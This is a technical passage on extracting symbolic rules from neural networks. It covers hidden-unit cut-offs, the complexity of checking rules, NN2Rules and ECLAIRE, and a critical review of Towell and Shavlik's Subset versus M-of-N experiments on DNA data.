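In the last row, A's sum exceeds its bias of 6.5, so A is on by the usual test and its rule "x₂ and x₃ and not x₅ and not x₆" is correct. The output unit's rule "A and not B" is also correct if A is 1 and B is 0, since 6 exceeds 4. But A's activation is only 0.62, so the output unit receives 3.7 and stays off, while the combined rules predict that it is on.

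The same thing happens for three other inputs that leave A's sum at 7. So the network is on for 11 inputs, not 15, and four of the eight combined rules each have one counterexample.

A stricter cut-off for the hidden units can prevent these errors. If A must be above 0.9 to count as on and B must be below 0.1 to count as off, the output unit receives at least 6 × 0.9 − 6 × 0.1 = 4.8, which is enough. Every combined rule is then true, but the rules cover only eight of the 11 inputs. A cut-off of 0.7 for A would cover all 11 without errors, because B's activation never exceeds 0.007 when it is off. The best cut-off for a hidden unit depends on the weights in the next layer and on the other hidden units, so one preset value for the whole network may be too strict for some units and too lenient for others.

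Hidden units that are nearly off can also cause errors. Ten units with activations of 0.1 and weights of +6 together contribute as much to the next layer as one fully active unit with the same weight, but rules that treat all ten as off omit this contribution.

Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N method deals with the problem by changing the network. After simplifying the weights, it keeps them fixed and retrains the biases with a slope factor of at least 5. In the small network, a slope of 5 would raise A's activation in the last row from 0.62 to 0.92 and make all the combined rules correct. However, it would also turn the output on for four inputs that previously left it off, so the rules would describe the altered network and not the original. Retraining the biases can reduce such differences but may not eliminate them.

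### Checking a rule against the whole network

Checking a rule for one unit takes one sum. Repeating that check layer by layer can reject true rules for a network, because hidden units can share inputs and may not all take their worst values at the same time. In the version of the small network where either A or B is enough, "x₁ and x₃" guarantees neither A nor B individually. A layer-by-layer test would assume that both could be off together and reject the rule, although it is true because at least one of them is always on.

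Thrun's Validity Interval Analysis, as *NN2Rules* describes it, uses ranges of activations instead. It starts with ranges for the inputs and the output, then works forwards and backwards through the layers, using linear programming to narrow each unit's range. If any range becomes empty, the starting ranges cannot all hold. To prove a rule, one can therefore assume its conditions and the opposite of its conclusion, and look for this contradiction. The method accounts for activations between 0 and 1, but it may fail to prove a true rule because it uses a separate range for each unit and so leaves out how the units vary together.

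No method can avoid this kind of failure and always be fast unless P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that checking extracted rules is co-NP-complete for networks of rectified linear units. Problems in co-NP are yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a short proof, which for a rule is based on a counterexample. Co-NP-complete problems are at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP, so they have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP.

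The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or". Wurm converts the list into a network:

1. For each variable, the network has one input and two hidden units, one for "true" and one for "false". The "true" unit rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0.5 to 1, and the "false" unit rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0.5 down to 0. At most one of them can be above 0.
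2. For each clause, the network adds up the units for its three literals and caps the total at 1.
3. The output unit adds up the clause values, subtracts one less than the number of clauses, and replaces a negative result with 0. It reaches 1 only if every clause value is 1.

The rule to check is "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". If some choice of values satisfies all the clauses, using those values as inputs makes the output 1 and breaks the rule. Conversely, if the output reaches 1, every clause contains a literal whose unit is above 0, and making those literals true satisfies all the clauses. A fast way to check the rule would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly. Checking the rule with some tolerance, such as whether the output stays below 0.5, is just as hard, because the output is always exactly 0 when the clauses cannot all be satisfied.

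Wurm also proves the result for networks of on/off units, but in this proof the difficulty comes from the rule's if-part rather than the network. The rule has an arbitrary logical formula as its condition and an impossible conclusion, so it holds only if the formula can never be true. The proof therefore doesn't apply to conjunctive rules, whose conditions are easy to satisfy.

Liu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any input can turn on the output of a network with one hidden layer of on/off units. The statement "the output is always off" is a rule with no conditions, so even the simplest possible rule can be hard to check. Their proof uses a network with one hidden unit for each clause of a logical formula and an output unit that turns on only when all the hidden units are on. Its weights are all −1, 0 or 1, so the problem is hard even when the weights are simple.

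With large whole-number weights, two hidden units are enough to make the problem hard. Liu and colleagues show this with the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 6, 10 and 14 and the target is 16. Each number is the weight from one input to both hidden units. The first hidden unit switches on when the total reaches 16, and the second when it reaches 17. The output unit is on only if the first is on and the second is off, which happens only when the total is exactly 16, as with 6 and 10.

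Liu and colleagues' dynamic program easily handles small numbers like these. For 20 inputs and two hidden units with thresholds of 95, its table has about 20 × 95² = 180,500 entries. A third such unit raises this to about 17 million, more than the 1,048,576 possible input combinations, so running the network on every combination would be quicker.

These theorems describe the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can check rules for every network, but the rules for a particular trained network may still be easy to check.

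### How later methods avoid or adapt the search

Rectified linear units pose a further problem for ordinary if-then rules. Wurm proves that a finite set of rules that only restrict the output's value cannot describe such a network exactly unless its output is constant. Any other network has a region of inputs where the output changes gradually. Within it, one can find a smaller region where each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere, then rearrange the outputs there slightly without breaking any rule.

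*NN2Rules* adapts subset search to these networks by attaching to each rule a formula for the unit's activation when the rule's conditions hold. In the paper's example, a network predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). One hidden unit adds weights of 4 for red, 1 for yellow, 1 for small, 2 for medium and 2 for big, then subtracts 5. Negative totals become 0.

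A tomato has only one colour and one size, so the program can subtract the lowest weight in each group from every weight in that group and add it to the constant. The total becomes 3 for red, plus 1 for medium or big, minus 3. The unit's activation is therefore 1 for red tomatoes that are medium or big and 0 for all others. The second hidden unit has the same values. The output unit adds the two activations and subtracts 1, which gives 1 for those tomatoes and −1 for all others. The final rules are that a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium, or red and big.

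For each unit in a later layer, the program combines the rules of the units below, adds up their formulas using the unit's weights, and searches the result for conditions that make the unit active. Because the formulas preserve the exact activations, the extracted rules give the same prediction as the network for every possible input. The method requires inputs with a limited number of categories.

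Merging p lists of n rules could produce nᵖ combinations. To reduce the work, *NN2Rules* makes every rule specify the features in a fixed order, starting with the first. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other. If no rule in a list is the beginning of another rule in the same list, merging two lists of 100 rules gives at most 200 rules instead of 10,000.

The drawback is that rules must include features that make no difference. If a unit depends only on the last of ten yes-or-no features, an ordinary DNF needs one rule with one condition. With the fixed order, the program needs 512 rules to state when the unit is on, one for each combination of the first nine features. The method is exact, but the number of rules can still grow exponentially with the number of features.

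ECLAIRE extracts rules without searching the weights. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik designed it to replace DeepRED and REM-D, two earlier methods for deep networks (*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, 2021). Those methods learn decision trees that link each layer to the one before, then substitute rules for each condition separately. If a rule has three conditions on hidden units and each condition has five rules, the substitution produces 125 combinations.

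ECLAIRE instead replaces the whole if-part of a rule at once, using training examples:

1. It runs the examples through the network and records the activations in every hidden layer, along with the network's predictions.
2. For each hidden layer, it learns a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations, and turns the tree into rules.
3. For each of these rules, it marks the examples that satisfy all the rule's conditions.
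4. It learns new rules that identify the marked examples from the original inputs, and gives them the same conclusion as the hidden-layer rule.

If step 4 finds five rules for an if-part with three conditions, the final list gains five rules, not 125. Decision-tree learning also sets the cut-offs for the activations, so ECLAIRE does not have to treat hidden units as on or off. With the tree-learning program C5.0, ECLAIRE's running time grows at most in proportion to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N is the number of examples and m is the largest number of activations in any layer. This is polynomial, but ECLAIRE can take up to a thousand times as long on ten times as many examples.

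ECLAIRE lacks the guarantee that made subset search attractive, because it derives its rules from examples and an input unlike any of them may be a counterexample. It also decides the final answer by a majority vote among the rules that apply, so a rule can be outvoted even when its conditions hold. If no rule applies, it uses a default class.

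## How accurate and readable the extracted rules are

Researchers had to limit the search on real networks and treat partly active hidden units as on or off, so they can only judge the quality of the resulting rules by experiment. In the most detailed experiment, Towell and Shavlik compared Subset with their M-of-N method on two DNA problems.

### Accuracy, fidelity and readability

Accuracy compares the rules' answers with the correct ones, whereas fidelity compares them with the network's. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defines them as

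fidelity = 1 − P(rules' answer ≠ network's answer)

accuracy = 1 − P(rules' answer ≠ correct answer)

where P is the proportion of test examples. Readability is harder to define. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, describes it as how easily people can inspect and understand a model. In practice, researchers usually count the rules and the conditions in each rule.

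For the example unit, a longer description buys higher fidelity:

| Rules kept | Conditions | Inputs with the same answer as the unit |
|---|---|---|
| none (always off) | 0 | 35 of 64 (55%) |
| x₁ and x₂ | 2 | 51 of 64 (80%) |
| x₁ and x₂; x₁ and x₃; x₂ and x₃ and x₄ | 7 | 61 of 64 (95%) |
| all seven minimal rules | 22 | 64 of 64 (100%) |

The first row is a reminder that a fidelity of 55% can mean that the rules contain no information at all.

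High fidelity does not guarantee high accuracy. Suppose the three rules in the third row are always correct. Since the unit agrees with them in 95% of cases, it is 95% accurate, and so are the seven minimal rules, which copy it perfectly. The three rules are more accurate but have a fidelity of only 95%. When a network gets a yes-or-no question wrong, its rules cannot match both the network and the correct answer.

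Zhou concludes that people should ignore fidelity when they want a readable and accurate classifier, and accuracy when they want to understand a particular network. The worst-case test suits the second goal because it guarantees agreement with the unit even when the unit is wrong.

### The two DNA problems

For the promoter problem, Towell and Shavlik used 106 DNA sequences. Half were promoters, and the other 53 were random stretches of a piece of virus DNA that the relevant protein does not bind to. The second problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps when making a protein and the parts it removes. About a quarter of the examples were centered on a boundary from a kept part to a removed part, a quarter were centered on the reverse, and half had neither at the center. Towell and Shavlik had 3,190 examples but used a random 1,000 to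 save computing time.

The networks started from rules in the biological literature, but these rules were inaccurate on their own. The 14 promoter rules rejected all 106 sequences, so they were right for half of them. The 21 splice-junction rules were right 61% of the time, mainly because they classified most sequences as "neither". They identified 40% of one kind of boundary and 3% of the other.

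Towell and Shavlik used tenfold cross-validation for all their tests. They divided the examples into ten parts, trained a network on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. They did this ten times, which gave 100 networks for each problem, and extracted rules from each network with both methods.

The M-of-N method first groups links with similar weights and gives each link its group's average weight. It then removes groups that cannot affect the unit, or that make no difference on any training example, and retrains the biases to compensate. Finally, it writes each unit as a weighted rule and simplifies the rule if it can. In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, a unit is on if 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. This becomes three rules: at least two of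 the first group, at least one of the first group with at least two of the second, or all three of the second. Subset would need 19 conjunctive rules for the same unit.

### Accuracy and fidelity

On new promoter examples, Subset's rules were about as accurate as those of three programs that do not use a neural network: C4.5, LINUS (which gives C4.5 the experts' intermediate terms as extra inputs) and EITHER (which edits the experts' rules directly). The M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than all four and about as accurate as the networks. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules, C4.5, LINUS and the networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, and Subset's rules were much less accurate. EITHER could not be tested on splice junctions because it cannot handle rules with negation.

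Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the training examples, and split the results by whether the network's own answer was right.

| | Promoters: Subset | Promoters: M-of-N | Splice junctions: Subset | Splice junctions: M-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement overall | 87% | 99% | 86% | 93% |
| When the network was right | 90% | 98% | 87% | 95% |
| When the network was wrong | 24% | 10% | 38% | 31% |

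(The paper's text gives 87% instead of 86% for Subset on splice junctions.)

M-of-N's overall agreement of 99% on promoters is inconsistent with its separate figures of 98% and 10%, because their average cannot exceed 98%. Subset's agreement was about 87% overall, 90% where the networks were right and 24% where they were wrong, which implies that the networks were right on about 95% of their training examples. With the same networks, M-of-N's overall agreement should be about 94%. If the split is correct, M-of-N therefore led Subset on promoters by about 7 percentage points, not 12.

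Towell and Shavlik plot the error rates as bars without numbers, but the split allows a rough estimate for the training examples. The promoter problem has only two possible answers, so rules that disagree with a wrong network must be right. This gives an error rate of about 11% for Subset and 2% for M-of-N. Splice junctions have three possible answers, so the estimates are ranges of 14–16% for Subset and 6–8% for M-of-N. Both methods did only slightly worse on new examples than on training examples.

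### When the network is wrong

Subset's rules repeated only about a quarter of the networks' mistakes on promoters, and the M-of-N rules repeated a tenth. Someone who reads the rules to learn why a network misclassified a sequence will therefore usually find that the rules classify it correctly. Overall fidelity doesn't reveal this problem because the networks made few mistakes on the training examples.

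One likely reason the extracted rules avoid some of the network's mistakes is that they leave out links with small weights. In later tests on artificial problems, Towell and Shavlik attributed the networks' mistakes on new examples to chance correlations among such links. The M-of-N method also retrains the biases on the correct answers, which should help its rules avoid more of the network's mistakes.

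A difference between the rules' answer and the network's could still serve as a warning that the network may be wrong. If the network misclassified five of 100 promoter examples, then going by the split, Subset's rules would differ from the network on about 13, including four of the five mistakes. The M-of-N rules would differ on six or seven, including four or five of the mistakes. Most warnings from the M-of-N rules would be justified, while most from Subset's would be false alarms. But these are training examples, whose correct answers are already known. Towell and Shavlik do not give the split for new examples, where a warning would be useful.

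### The length of the lists

Subset produced an average of 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. With about five and three conditions per rule, respectively, a single rule is easy to read, but few people would read the whole list. The M-of-N method produced fewer rules than the experts' original 14 and 21, with about as many conditions in total. This count slightly favors M-of-N because it excludes the extra rules that the final simplification can create.

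Saito and Nakano's medical system had the same difficulty as Subset. Towell and Shavlik report that it produced more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 outputs, even with each rule limited to four conditions.

Individual M-of-N rules are often harder to understand than Subset's. They are slightly longer on average and contain more negated conditions. Towell and Shavlik call the nine promoter rules they print "somewhat murky", and five of them are still weighted sums. In one, the "minus10" region is present if 3.0 times the number of matches with one DNA pattern, plus 1.8 times the number of matches with another, exceeds 10.

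The 36 Subset rules printed for the same network were extracted under the tighter caps mentioned earlier, so they are a poor guide to Subset's accuracy, but they show why conjunctive rules can be repetitive. Under three of them, the "minus35" region is present if hidden units a and b, a and d, or b and d are on. A single 2-of-3 rule would express this more clearly. The 12 rules for "minus10" similarly approximate a 3-of-7 rule.

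These inaccurate rules still contain a useful finding. The experts' rules required the two binding regions and a particular "conformation", a suitable twist in the DNA helix. The networks had learned to ignore conformation, and both the Subset and the M-of-N rules leave it out. EITHER also dropped it, which suggests that the conformation rules were unhelpful for these data.

Towell and Shavlik judged readability from these counts and from their own reading of the rules. They cite George Miller's paper on the number seven as a limit on how much people can process at once, but they report no test of whether biologists could use either set of rules.

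### How fair the comparison was

Subset was Towell and Shavlik's "straw man", and they capped its search, so their results measure capped subset search, not the exact method. Without caps, the extracted rules would disagree with the network only because some hidden units are partly active.

However, nobody could have run the exact method on a unit with 228 inputs. In their 1991 report on an earlier version of the experiment, Towell and Shavlik say that making the search manageable reduces accuracy somewhat. The comparison is a reasonable test of what a user could get from subset search at the time. The caps also cannot have made Subset's lists look longer than necessary, since higher caps would generally produce more rules.

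Towell and Shavlik report fidelity at only one setting of the caps for each problem, so it is unclear how quickly fidelity improves as the caps rise. Subset would look like an accurate method with long rule lists if 600 rules had raised fidelity from 87% to 98%, but impractical for these networks if it had taken 60,000.

Subset used only the weights, whereas the M-of-N method also used the training examples to decide which links to remove and to retrain the biases. Measuring fidelity on those examples therefore favours M-of-N. The accuracy results are better evidence because they come from new examples, and M-of-N was more accurate on these too. But retraining may account for some of its lead, and Towell and Shavlik did not try retraining the biases before running Subset.

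The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the result. In the 1991 version, which used 11 repetitions of cross-validation, M-of-N beat Subset on both problems with 99.5% confidence. The paired t-tests assume that the results are independent, but they are not, because each repetition reuses the same examples. Repeating the procedure shows how much the result depends on how the examples are divided, but it adds no new promoters to the original 53.

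Both problems may also suit M-of-N rules unusually well. A protein can bind to a promoter if enough of several possible chemical bonds form, no matter which ones. Towell and Shavlik acknowledge this and say that subset algorithms might be equally accurate on problems whose solutions are sets of conjunctive rules.

### A test with known answers

Their own paper included such a problem. The MONKS problems, which other researchers designed to compare learning programs, use 432 imaginary figures described by six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. In the first problem, a figure belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red, which takes only four short conjunctive rules. In the second, exactly two of six conditions must hold, which takes 15 rules with six conditions each in DNF.

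Towell and Shavlik gave each network a deliberately flawed version of the correct rules, such as one with a missing or unnecessary condition. They then trained it on larger and larger samples until the network and both sets of extracted rules classified all 432 figures correctly. They averaged the results over 25 repetitions for each of five flawed versions of the first problem and eight of the second. With seven other versions of the second problem, the networks could not learn even the training examples.

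In all but one of the 13 cases, the M-of-N rules became fully correct with fewer examples than the network needed. Subset usually needed more examples than either, but it needed fewer than the network on several versions and fewer than M-of-N on one. On one version of the first problem, Subset never found a fully correct set of rules, although the network reliably learned that version from half of the figures. Four conjunctive rules would have been enough, so the rule format can't explain this failure.

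This test measures the rules' accuracy, not their fidelity to the network. Rules can become fully correct before the network does only if they differ from it, so an exact translation could never have done so. The MONKS problems would have been a good opportunity to test an exact translation because their six features have only 17 possible values in total. A unit with one input for each value has 131,072 candidate sets, few enough to search without caps. Towell and Shavlik do not say what caps they used here.

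### Wind shear and later comparisons

Fu tested KT on wind shear. According to *Automated Microburst*, an article from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, wind shear from thunderstorms had caused 21 aircraft accidents in the United States since 1975, killing 438 people. Fu reported that the test was a success in the abstract of the main 1991 paper and in a shorter summary the same year, but neither gives the number of examples, the error rate or the number of rules. To judge a warning system, one would also need to know how many of the errors were missed wind shears and how many were false alarms. The result shows that KT ran on a practical problem, but it can't be compared with the DNA results.

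*Rule generation from neural networks* (Fu, 1994) claims in its abstract that rules from a neural network performed better than those from a decision tree in noisy conditions, but the abstract gives no figures. Such an advantage is plausible with noisy data, but it does not extend to every problem, since Subset's rules were no better than C4.5's on promoters and worse on splice junctions.

Some later comparisons left both algorithms out. *A Hybrid Heuristic-Exhaustive Search Approach for Rule Extraction* uses BRAINNE instead of KT as the neural-network method in its tests on the MONKS problems, irises and diabetes. Craven instead used M-of-N, with added training that encourages weights to form groups, and compared its fidelity with Trepan's.
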